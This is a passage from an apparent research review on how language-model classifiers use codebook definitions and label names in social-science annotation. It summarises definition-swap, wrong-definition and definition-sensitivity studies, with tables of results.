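He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, give an example from political event coding. Their swapped codebook puts the definition of a threat under the name AID. A model that follows the codebook should answer AID for the sentence "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree", but the model in their example answered THREATEN.

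Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They used three datasets that Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, had prepared from political science projects: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. They gave Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the swapped codebook and no labelled examples. The figures are averages over ten rearrangements, with 1,000 texts from each dataset.

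| Texts | Labels | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Followed neither | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence reports | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Some answers would match the swapped definition by chance. If the model had ignored the definitions, each valid answer other than the original label would have had a 1 in J − 1 chance of matching. The expected match rates are then 6.2 per cent for protests, 7.1 for violence and 1.3 for manifestos. The actual rates are roughly twice as high, so the model did follow the swapped definitions in some answers, but not many.

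The swap also caused errors that these matches do not measure. With the correct codebook, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.545 on the violence reports (weighted F1 averages the F1 of each category in proportion to how common it is). With swapped definitions, only 21 per cent of its answers agreed with the original labels, and nearly two thirds agreed with neither the original nor the swapped mapping. If the model had used only the names and ignored the definitions, its accuracy would have held up. The conflicting information seems to have disrupted its classification.

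A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better on two of the datasets. It followed the swapped definition on 24.5 per cent of both the protest and the violence reports, and kept the original label on 57 per cent of the protest reports and 45 per cent of the violence reports. On manifestos it never followed the swapped definition and kept the original label half the time. These figures come from 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement, so they are much less certain than those for Mistral-7B.

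### Fine-tuning on the original labels

Researchers often fine-tune a model when its answers are not accurate enough. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the same data, which raised its weighted F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82. The model may have learned to apply the codebook, or only how the annotators labelled texts.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the swap with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the scores with the correct codebook on all three datasets. With swapped codebooks, it increased the share of answers that kept the original label in every case, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share that followed the definition fell by 3 to 4 points on protest reports for both models. It rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, by 2 points, and the share that kept the original label rose more there.

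The training labels all followed the original mapping, so training did not reward the model for checking which definition appeared under which name. In AmbiBench, by contrast, davinci learned to tell two features apart after training on prompts in which both features varied. Mishra and colleagues did not try the equivalent, which would be to train on many differently arranged codebooks.

### What retrieved examples add

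The other common remedy is to add labelled examples to the prompt. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues added the 8, 10 or 20 most similar training texts as demonstrations, depending on the dataset. The table shows weighted F1 on the test sets with the correct codebook and labels.

| Method | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, codebook only | .404 | .658 | .548 |
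| Mistral-7B, retrieved examples only | .555 | .710 | .778 |
| Mistral-7B, codebook and retrieved examples | .551 | .677 | .774 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook only | .485 | .652 | .704 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, retrieved examples only | .610 | .685 | .805 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, codebook and retrieved examples | .570 | .639 | .806 |
| Most common label among the retrieved examples | .515 | .649 | .760 |

Once the prompt contained similar examples, the codebook improved the score little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. The last row uses no language model. It picks the most common label among the retrieved examples, and that alone recovers 74 to 93 per cent of Mistral-7B's improvement over the codebook on manifestos and violence reports. The language models helped most when the retrieved labels were divided, while the simple count did as well or better when all the labels agreed.

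In all 12 comparisons, randomly chosen examples led to lower scores than the examples most similar to the text being classified. Retrieving examples separately for each category, so that every category was represented, also worked less well than retrieving the most similar texts overall, even though it put 98 examples into each manifesto prompt instead of 8.

These results fit the theory of few-shot learning well. The retrieved texts show how annotators labelled nearly identical cases, which can be enough to decide the new case without a stated rule. But they don't help if the researcher changes the rule, because their labels still follow the old one.

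### When definitions and demonstrations disagree

Mishra and colleagues also tested this by exchanging just two labels in each codebook, such as PROTEST and RALLY, or ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM. They kept the retrieved texts the same and swapped the definitions, the labels on the demonstrations, or both. In the table, the first column of scores is measured against the original labels, and the other two against the new ones.

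| Texts and model | Nothing swapped | Definitions swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, Mistral-7B | .551 | .415 | .529 |
| Manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | .570 | .433 | .563 |
| Protests, Mistral-7B | .677 | .221 | .567 |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | .639 | .279 | .597 |
| Violence, Mistral-7B | .774 | .370 | .739 |
| Violence, Llama-3.3-70B | .806 | .392 | .793 |

Relabelling the demonstrations to match the swapped definitions raised F1 under the new mapping by .114 to .401. The gain was smallest on manifestos, where only about 18 per cent of the texts belonged to the two swapped categories. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition instead of two, Mistral-7B scored no more than .025 with the old demonstrations and between .485 and .704 with relabelled ones.

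A researcher who revises a codebook but leaves last year's examples in the prompt will therefore probably get last year's categories. But the large gains do not show that the models had started to use the definitions, because models can learn the new mapping from relabelled demonstrations alone, and Mishra and colleagues computed F1 for prompts without definitions only against the original labels.

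A second comparison suggests that the codebook has more influence. Mishra and colleagues kept the definitions correct and swapped only the demonstrations' labels between two categories. They then took the test texts that Llama-3.3-70B had assigned to either category and counted how often the swap made it switch to the other.

| Texts | Swapped demonstrations alone | With the correct codebook added |
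|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 71% | 9% |
| Protests | 69% | 20% |
| Violence | 89% | 79% |

The codebook almost cancelled the effect of the misleading examples for manifestos but hardly helped for violence reports. The familiar names and the definitions supported the same answers in this comparison, so the codebook's influence may come from either.

### Slightly wrong and completely wrong definitions

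A swap is an extreme error, but a definition can also be slightly wrong. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, wrote definitions at three levels of accuracy. In the inference task, a slightly wrong definition of "entailment" is that the second sentence is possibly true given the first, rather than necessarily true. A completely wrong definition of "contradiction" is that the second sentence must be true whenever the first is. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

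| Model and task | Wrong | Slightly wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, inference | declined to answer | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-3, inference | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3, inference | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, inference | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, hate speech | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-3, hate speech | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, fact-checking | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

LLaMA-3 and Mistral-7B did much worse on inference when given completely wrong definitions, so these models were using the definitions. Phi-3, the smallest model in the study, was barely affected. GPT-4 was the only model to flag the definitions as conflicting and decline to classify the sentences. Slightly wrong definitions made little difference on inference, and GPT-4 scored the same with them as with correct ones.

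Only the larger differences deserve much weight, because scores varied even among the three parts of the study that used correct definitions. For example, GPT-4's scores on hate speech ranged from 0.36 to 0.44, and Mistral-7B's on inference from 0.32 to 0.51. GPT-4's gain from slightly wrong to correct definitions of hate speech is no bigger than its range with correct definitions alone.

Correct definitions did not always help either. Mohammadi and colleagues found that all four models did better on inference without a definition, and adding one lowered GPT-4's score from 0.86 to 0.80. Definitions raised GPT-4's scores by 0.03 to 0.05 on the three other tasks, including one about aspects of well-being in mental-health posts. The models' training data probably included thousands of inference questions, so a definition added less information.

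Mohammadi and colleagues also tried every possible rearrangement of definitions and labels. Average scores fell from 0.83 to 0.74 for GPT-4 on inference and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech. These averages understate the effect of a full swap because, with three labels, three of the five wrong rearrangements leave one label with its proper definition. Mohammadi and colleagues also do not make clear whether they scored an answer that followed a misplaced definition as right or wrong, so we cannot infer from the small falls whether the models mostly followed the definitions they were given.

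### Codebook tests that leave the names in place

Halterman and Keith proposed seven tests of whether a model can use a researcher's codebook, several of which involve no swapping. The simplest tests check whether the model returns only permitted labels and whether it can name a category when given its definition word for word from the codebook. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model did well on these, so they could at least find the right passage in the codebook. OLMo-7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it.

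A harder test added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model passes only if it answers correctly in all four cases, with and without the rule and with and without the sentence. It should reject the category only when both are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. The scoring is strict, since a model that gets the unaltered document wrong fails automatically. A sentence about elephants is also odd enough in a report on a riot that a model might treat it as noise.

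Mistakes on real texts are more persuasive. The manifesto codebook excludes education from its category for support of the welfare state, but Mistral-7B gave that label to a sentence in favour of more education funding. It also labelled a protest report RALLY, apparently because the word "rally" occurred in the first sentence, although the report fitted the definition of a demonstration.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook for the violence reports. Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.53 with the complete codebook, 0.20 with only the label names and their one-sentence definitions, and 0.29 with the label names alone. Without the examples, clarifications and exclusions, then, adding definitions lowered the score. Both short versions also lacked the closing reminder to answer with a label only. Removing that reminder from the complete codebook lowered the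 score by 0.11, so the format of the answers may explain some of the short versions' lower scores.

He and colleagues found a clearer benefit from detailed guidance. Their task was to sort what one political actor does to another into 15 categories, with fine distinctions between them. For example, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest, and ending one after negotiations is a concession. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average macro-F1 (the plain average over categories) of 0.457 with label names alone. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples, exclusions and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. All four models improved at each step. On the simpler question of whether an action was cooperative or hostile, the full codebook added only 0.02, because the label names already made most of that distinction clear.

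He and colleagues then altered the codebook in three ways and reran 312 of the texts. Reversing the order of the categories in the detailed codebook changed 21.2 per cent of the answers, although the definitions stayed the same. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed this. The table gives weighted F1, averaged over the models, for the other two changes.

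| Prompt | Accuracy, unaltered | Neutral names such as LABEL_1 | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Detailed codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| One demonstration per category, no definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |
| Detailed codebook with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Passages retrieved from the detailed codebook | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |

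Swapping the names brought every method's score below 0.20, but the swap was incomplete. The instructions at the top of the detailed codebook still stated, for example, that a protest to make a request counts as PROTEST, so a model that gave that answer was following part of its instructions. Some definitions also still mentioned other categories by their old names. He and colleagues acknowledge that the result cannot separate the effect of familiar names from that of contradictory guidance.

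### Does a swap test anything that matters?

A careful human coder who found the definition of a threat under the heading AID would assume a printing error and either ask about it or quietly restore the original order. A codebook that contradicts its own headings is more likely to be a mistake than a deliberate choice, so its definitions are unreliable evidence. Keeping the original label may then be a better guess than following the swapped definition, and GPT-4's refusal to answer looks more sensible still. None of these studies gave the swapped codebooks to people, so there is no human score to compare with.

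Neutral names largely avoid the objection, because LABEL_1 has no ordinary meaning to contradict. With neutral names, the models in He and colleagues' study kept most of their accuracy as long as they had definitions, scoring between 0.52 and 0.63 on 15 categories. This is good evidence that even small models can classify from definitions. They mostly stop doing so when a familiar name conflicts with the definition.

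The label names seem to cause more of the problem on some texts than on others. Mishra and colleagues ran a version of their two-label swap with neutral identifiers in place of the names, while the demonstrations still followed the old mapping. On protest reports, F1 under the new definitions rose from .221 to .480 for Mistral-7B and from .279 to .454 for Llama-3.3-70B, so familiar words such as "rally" had caused a large part of the problem. On violence reports, F1 rose by only about .03 for each model, probably because the old demonstrations had more influence there than the names.

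Real codebooks often contain milder conflicts between names and definitions, such as the welfare category that excludes education. The swaps exaggerate a real weakness, so they are a poor measure of how often it causes errors in practice. Tests that replace one legitimate definition with another would measure this better. A researcher whose category departs from the usual meaning of its name would do well to rename it.

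### Rules that should not apply

The swap results come from models of modest size. The largest model tested by He and colleagues had 9 billion parameters, and the largest tested by Mishra and colleagues had 70 billion. The strongest model in any of these experiments is GPT-4, released in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a definition-swap test on a frontier model from 2026.

The nearest evidence on such models concerns factual questions. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell when a rule shown in its examples should be used to answer the next question. They wrote 3,500 prompts, each presenting a false theory with several worked examples. In one, a user's home-made theory of mechanics calculates force by multiplying an object's mass by its final speed and dividing by the time. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a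 real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. Standard physics uses the change in speed and gives 8 newtons, while the false theory gives 24. The model has to infer that the rule is false from wording that presents it as, say, a personal theory, because the prompts do not say so outright.

| Model | Standard answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
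| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% |

All of these models can do school physics, so the wrong answers mostly come from following the examples. Li and colleagues measured the influence of different parts of the prompt by deleting them, using smaller Qwen3 base models and counting only answers that matched one of the two rules. Removing the worked examples raised the share of standard answers by 30 percentage points on average, and removing the statement that introduced the theory raised it by 7.5. As in the experiments with political texts, the examples had more influence than the description.

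Training can shift this balance in either direction. Symbol tuning, an existing method, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that models learn to rely on demonstrations. It cut Qwen3-14B's share of standard answers from 24 to 8 per cent. Li and colleagues instead trained the model on pairs of prompts that contained the same question, where the demonstrated rule applied in only one of the two. This raised the share to 37 per cent and also improved the model's performance on ordinary few-shot tasks. The result is narrower than one from a classifier would be, but it suggests that models can be trained to recognise when a description should limit what they learn from the examples.

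Some of the failures may come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt. In the mechanics example, the user defines "motion force" as the object's "actual average net force" and then asks for that quantity. Someone who answers 24 could be using the user's definition, much as a coder is supposed to use a codebook's definition even when it differs from the ordinary one.

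## Tests that replace one legitimate definition with another

Codebook definitions usually differ from a word's ordinary meaning only in borderline cases. Published codebooks disagree about which crowds count as protests, for example, but no real codebook defines AID as a threat. Researchers can use such disagreements to test a model by keeping the label name, giving the model first one published definition and then another, and comparing its answers. The change affects only which borderline cases the category includes, and both definitions fit the label, so neither looks like a printing error.

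The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counted labour strikes and pickets as protests in its 2021 rules but excluded them in its 2024 rules. One event note describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. A model that relied on its own idea of a protest would classify it the same way under both sets of rules. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave the note to three current models. All three included it under the 2021 definition and excluded it under the 2024 one, citing the rule about workers' pickets.

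### Definition sensitivity and the paraphrase floor

A new definition also brings new wording, which can change a model's answers on its own, so Mamaev and colleagues measured both effects. They collected 25 published definitions of six concepts, five for protest and four each for assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice without changing the requirements, which made 39 prompts. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled each concept's texts with every prompt for that concept. The labels were INCLUDE, EXCLUDE and INDETERMINATE, the last for texts that omit a fact the definition requires, such as the size of a crowd.

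For two prompts d and d′, the disagreement rate is

δ(d, d′) = (number of texts with different labels under d and d′) / (number of texts labelled under both)

Definition sensitivity is the average of δ over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept (ten pairs for protest and six for each of the others). The paraphrase floor is the average of δ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. If a model reacted only to wording, the two figures should be about equal. The table gives the sensitivity first and the floor second, as percentages of texts.

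| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

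Sensitivity ranges from 2.9 to 61.0 per cent and the floor from 1.4 to 22.2 per cent. In all 18 combinations, sensitivity is between 1.8 and 7.0 times the floor.

The concepts are harder to compare with one another because their texts were chosen differently. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases among the protest and assassination texts, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so ordinary news would probably produce less disagreement. The hate-speech texts were a random sample, and no model labelled more than 3.3 per cent of them as hateful under any definition. Most were far from the boundary, so changing the definition had little effect on their labels. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports similar stability on random posts, with 95 to 96 per cent of the flagging decisions by Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 staying the same however detailed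 the policy text was.

### Did the models apply the rules?

Disagreement does not show that a model applied either definition correctly, and Mamaev and colleagues had no human labels to check against. Two published definitions probably differ more in length and style than two paraphrases do, so the floor based on paraphrases may understate the effect of wording.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Under the stricter CCC rules of 2024, labels should move from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE. Gemma made 264 such changes and 10 in the opposite direction, Qwen 284 and 8, and Sonnet 309 and 14. Incidental differences in wording would be unlikely to favour one direction so strongly. The share of texts labelled INCLUDE fell by 7.3 percentage points for Gemma and 8.5 for Qwen, but by only 1.7 for Sonnet. Sonnet also moved about 240 more texts from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE than from INCLUDE to INDETERMINATE,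 which a stricter rule does not obviously explain.

All three models also ranked the five protest definitions in the same order from strictest to broadest. With the broadest definition, the models counted between 7 and 12 times as many protests in the same 3,249 texts as with the strictest. However, the models applied the same definition differently. With the definition from the conflict database ACLED, which counts demonstrations of three or more people, Sonnet labelled 54.4 per cent of the texts INCLUDE and Qwen 22.4 per cent.

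Two of the assassination definitions differ only in whether the target has to die, so any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. When the models included a text under the stricter definition, they also included it under the looser one 90.4 to 95.5 per cent of the time. They were therefore mostly consistent, but made a noticeable number of logical errors.

To check comprehension, Mamaev and colleagues showed the models a definition with no text to label and asked what its rule required. On the protest and assassination definitions, Gemma and Sonnet each answered 48 of 50 questions correctly and Qwen answered 49. On the other four concepts, Gemma answered 83 of 88 correctly and Qwen 86. Misunderstanding of the rules therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement. The check is still weak, because a model may restate a rule correctly and then fail to apply it,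 as Halterman and Keith's smaller models did.

Mamaev and colleagues planned to report disagreement separately for each attribute on which definitions conflict, such as minimum crowd size, but they reported only the overall rates. Separate rates would have linked the changes to particular clauses much more firmly than a few chosen examples do.

### The 61 per cent for fake news

The study found the highest sensitivity on fake news, but we can learn little about individual texts from that result. The texts are single-sentence claims, and some of the definitions require facts about the news outlet that the claims do not contain. With each of five of the six fake-news prompts, Sonnet gave at least 98.8 per cent of the claims the same label. Two of these prompts therefore disagreed on almost every claim when one mostly produced EXCLUDE and the other INDETERMINATE, and on almost none when both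 mostly produced the same label.

The floor of 22.2 per cent has a similar cause. Sonnet received the claims in batches of up to 50. With the original wording of one definition, it labelled four of the twelve batches INDETERMINATE and the rest EXCLUDE, while with both paraphrases it labelled everything EXCLUDE. The original therefore disagreed with each paraphrase on a third of the claims, and the paraphrases agreed with each other completely, so the three pairwise disagreement rates average 22.2 per cent. When Mamaev and colleagues reran one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to EXCLUDE. The 600 claims were in effect a sample of 12 batches. Without this case, the highest sensitivity is 53.7 per cent and the highest floor is 15.2 per cent.

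Sonnet's other floors also include some random variation, because Mamaev and colleagues could not set its temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Repeating the same prompt on a small sample of assassination texts changed 12.2 per cent of the labels, about as many as a paraphrase did.

### Prompts that say too little

Other studies have found much greater sensitivity to wording. Pecher and colleagues argue that a large part of it comes from prompts that never state the task. They compared ten minimal prompts, which end with phrases such as "My feedback to the film is", with ten that name the task and list the permitted labels. On film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 69.2 per cent with the minimal prompts and 85.4 per cent with the others. The standard deviation across wordings fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points on film reviews and from 14.4 to 0.6 points on multiple-choice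 exam questions.

With a minimal prompt, the label words are unlikely continuations of the text. For news articles, the model gave "world" an average probability of 0.005 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after an instruction. A choice between such improbable labels can easily depend on small details of the prompt. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states. In the middle layers, these classifiers worked nearly as well with minimal prompts as with instructions. The information needed to classify the text was therefore present in the model, and the missing instruction mainly affected its output.

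Instructions did not remove all the sensitivity to wording, and on news topics they often increased the variation between wordings. Mamaev and colleagues' prompts defined the category and specified the labels, but a paraphrase still changed some answers. Pecher and colleagues' instructions name "positive" and "negative" without defining either, so a prompt can state the task clearly and still leave the boundary of a category undefined.

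### Adding one clause at a time

Published definitions differ in many ways at once. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) avoids this by building definitions from parts with fixed wording, so that two definitions can differ by a single clause. One clause excludes attacks, even offensive ones, on a person's personality, ideas or opinions. Another includes hate speech expressed implicitly, for example through irony or coded language.

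They tested three fairly small models without giving them labelled examples. On an artificial test set, adding the exception to a definition that already mentioned implicit hate reduced Mistral-7B's error rate on harmless texts that look hateful from 28.4 to 26.0 per cent, but raised its error rate on some kinds of real hate speech by at least 4 percentage points. This trade-off would be expected if the exception moved the boundary between hateful and harmless text. Whether definitions helped overall depended on the model. Flan-T5 did better with every definition than with none, while Llama 3 did best without a definition on two of the three datasets.

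### The match with a model's own concept

One possible reason for such differences is that some models already have a concept close to the definition they receive. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured this match for nine models, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, on datasets of toxic comments. They first asked each model to describe in its own words what content counts as, say, toxic. A sentence encoder, the kind of network that SetFit starts with, then converted the model's description and the dataset's official definition into lists of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over six encoders:

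match = (1/6) × Σ cos(description, definition)

Casanova and colleagues compared this score with accuracy when the prompt named the concept but did not define it. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation was +0.74, but much of that arose because some datasets are easier than others. The partial correlation, controlling for dataset, was +0.41, so the score accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy that differences between datasets do not explain. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive correlation.

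When the prompt included the official definition, the partial correlation fell to +0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. This drop would be expected if a definition partly makes up for a poor match. The +0.41 may be slightly too high, because Casanova and colleagues tried several versions of the score and chose the one that correlated best with performance. The way a model describes a concept may also differ from how it applies that concept.

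### Errors corrected and correct answers broken

Casanova and colleagues next retested each model on the texts it had labelled wrongly without a definition. They tried prompts with a definition, four labelled examples or both, and also used a program to select examples. They report that the additional prompting corrected only 34.8 per cent of the errors.

This is not the success rate of good instructions. The calculation counts each error once for every prompt tried, and at least half of those prompts contained a definition from a different dataset. The rate for the correct definition alone follows from two other results. Adding it changed 11.3 per cent of all answers and raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 per cent. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or breaks a correct answer, so for every 100 texts

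corrected + broken = 11.3

corrected − broken = 82.0 − 80.3 = 1.7

The correct definition therefore fixed about 6.5 wrong answers (33 per cent of the errors) and made 4.8 correct answers wrong (only 6 per cent of the correct answers). Because correct answers were about four times as common as errors, the new errors cancelled most of the gain.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The success rate peaked at 51.8 per cent for errors made with 60 to 70 per cent confidence and dropped to 20.8 per cent above 90 per cent confidence. In a separate test, six models that received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7 per cent of their errors in total. Automatically selected examples did no better on average than the definition alone.

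Some of these errors may be in the datasets. Šuppa and Kopčan found that annotators do not always follow their official definition, and when they don't, a model that applies it correctly is marked wrong. But the limits extend beyond toxicity. On irony and subjectivity, the correct definition raised average accuracy only from 65.1 to 68.5 per cent, while examples raised it to 78.8.

### Wrong but reasonable definitions

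Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets, which were reasonable but wrong for the labels being predicted. The narrow definitions require an attack on somebody's identity, such as race or religion, and the broad ones cover subtle insults or general rudeness. In the table, the fourth column gives the share of texts labelled positive minus the true share, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong with the new definition, averaged over the nine models. Its first entry comes from the calculation above.

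| Definition | Scope | Accuracy | Excess positives | Confidence | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | varies | 82.0% | – | 88.1% | 6.0% |
| Fox News hate speech | narrow | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% | 9.3% |
| Twitter hate speech | narrow | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% | 13.9% |
| GameTox toxicity | medium | 79.6% | +0.5 | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| OLID offensive language | medium | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% | 6.1% |
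| General toxicity | broad | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% | 6.2% |
| Gaming toxicity | broad | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% | 11.0% |

The models assigned too few positive labels under narrow definitions and too many under broad ones, so they adjusted their boundary to the definition. The borrowed texts also contain their own label names, such as "Hateful" and "Offensive", which may have contributed to the shift.

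The Fox News definition averaged 82.6 per cent accuracy on datasets where it was the wrong definition, against 82.0 for the correct one. Casanova and colleagues suggest that it may match the models' own concept better, but the comparison is uneven because the 82.6 average leaves out the Fox News comments, for which the definition is correct and which are among the hardest to classify. Only the gaming definition was wrong for all five main datasets, and it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

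The models that were easiest to correct could also be easy to mislead. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest correction rate, 44.2 per cent, but the Twitter definition made 21.0 per cent of its correct answers wrong.

Stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent under every definition, compared with 87 per cent without one. Casanova and colleagues point out that this confidence is about whether the answer fits the given instructions, not whether the instructions are right. A human coder with a plausible but wrong definition would probably feel equally sure. Sending only low-confidence answers for human review will therefore not reveal that the prompt contains the wrong definition.

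### Why these definitions work when swapped ones fail

In the swapping tests, models mostly failed to follow a definition when it appeared under the wrong familiar name. The two sets of results are compatible if a definition can adjust what a label covers within the ordinary meaning of its name but usually cannot override that meaning.

Bayes' rule is consistent with this, because the same description can settle the task for a learner with no strong preference and fail with one that strongly favours another reading. The ordinary sense of "protest" leaves it open whether a nurses' picket counts, so a definition can easily decide the question. The ordinary sense of "aid" almost rules out threats, so a definition of the same strength would not be enough to include them. This account fits the low correction rate for confident errors. It also fits the results of He and colleagues, whose models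 classified far better from definitions when the names were neutral than when they were swapped.

Differences between the models could also explain part of the contrast. The swapping tests used older models, most of them small, whereas Mamaev and colleagues used current ones, which may follow instructions better. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Casanova and colleagues found that reasonable definitions shifted their nine models' average answers in the expected direction. Those nine included Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, which mostly failed the swaps. But Casanova and colleagues' tasks had only two labels, compared with 8 to 49 in the swapping tests by Mishra and colleagues.

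A direct test would give old and new models the same texts and a series of definitions for one label name, each further from the name's ordinary meaning. For PROTEST, the series could start with a published definition that excludes strikes, continue with an invented one that includes football crowds, and end with the definition of aid. Researchers would also present each definition under a neutral name such as LABEL_1. They would count how often the models follow the definition on texts where it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of PROTEST.

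If familiar names are the obstacle, the models should follow the definitions less often as these move further from the usual meaning of "protest", but only when the label is PROTEST, not when it is LABEL_1. A similar decline under both names would suggest that the stranger definitions are harder to apply. If only the old models declined under PROTEST, better instruction-following in the newer ones would be the likelier explanation. Another version of the test could state that the unusual definition is deliberate, to rule out the possibility that the models treat it as a misprint. People could also label the same texts, to show how much of the effect is specific to language models.

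## Written definitions in real annotation and moderation work

The tests so far measured whether models follow a settled definition. People who run annotation projects first have to settle the definition, and the one they write may not cover all the cases that turn up in their texts. Even a learner that follows it perfectly has to guess on the cases it leaves out, so the task is still ambiguous despite its written description.

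### What a codebook entry contains

Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three levels of definition. The simplest is the label name alone, as in "Is this a protest?". A dictionary definition adds the general meaning of the word. A stipulative definition fixes the meaning for one project, with conditions and exceptions that no dictionary gives.

Their comparison of four published codebooks shows why social scientists usually need the third kind. ACLED's definition of a protest requires at least three people and excludes online protests, hunger strikes and violence by the protesters. CAMEO, a coding scheme for news about political events, treats riots and hunger strikes as kinds of protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium sets no minimum size and includes online protests. The correct label for a report that "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses"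 can therefore differ between projects.

Most entries add clarifications, exclusions and examples to the definition. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) wrote a full entry for "climate security" to repeat an earlier study of speeches at the United Nations. The table paraphrases their entry.

| Part | Content | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
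| Definition | The speaker calls climate change a security issue, compares it to war or terrorism, or presents it as a threat to existence that needs urgent action | Does any mention of environmental damage count? |
| Clarification | Talk of survival or rising seas counts only if it presents a direct threat and conveys urgency | Does a plain statement that islands may flood count? |
| Exclusion | Security terms do not count when they refer to a separate issue | Does a speech on terrorism that also mentions the climate count? |
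| Positive example | A Pacific state warns that entire countries may drown | How strong does the language have to be? |
| Negative example | A speaker proposes an international tax to pay for environmental protection | Is it enough to call the climate a global challenge? |

The Pacific speech mentions survival, sea level and urgency, so a coder who saw only that speech could not tell which of them was required. The definition and the clarification specify what is required, and the example shows roughly where the threshold lies.

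Researchers once had little choice but to write such entries, because human coders would ask whether labour strikes count or how many people must be present. A language model usually returns a plausible label rather than a clarifying question. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure" and argue that it tempts researchers to skip defining their concept.

### How a missing rule distorts later results

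Researchers rarely want the labels for their own sake. They may want to know how common protests are, or whether protests change votes. A common method is to have a model label every document and experts label a small random sample, then use the sample to correct for the model's errors. For the share of documents that report a protest, the correction is

corrected share = model's share overall − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

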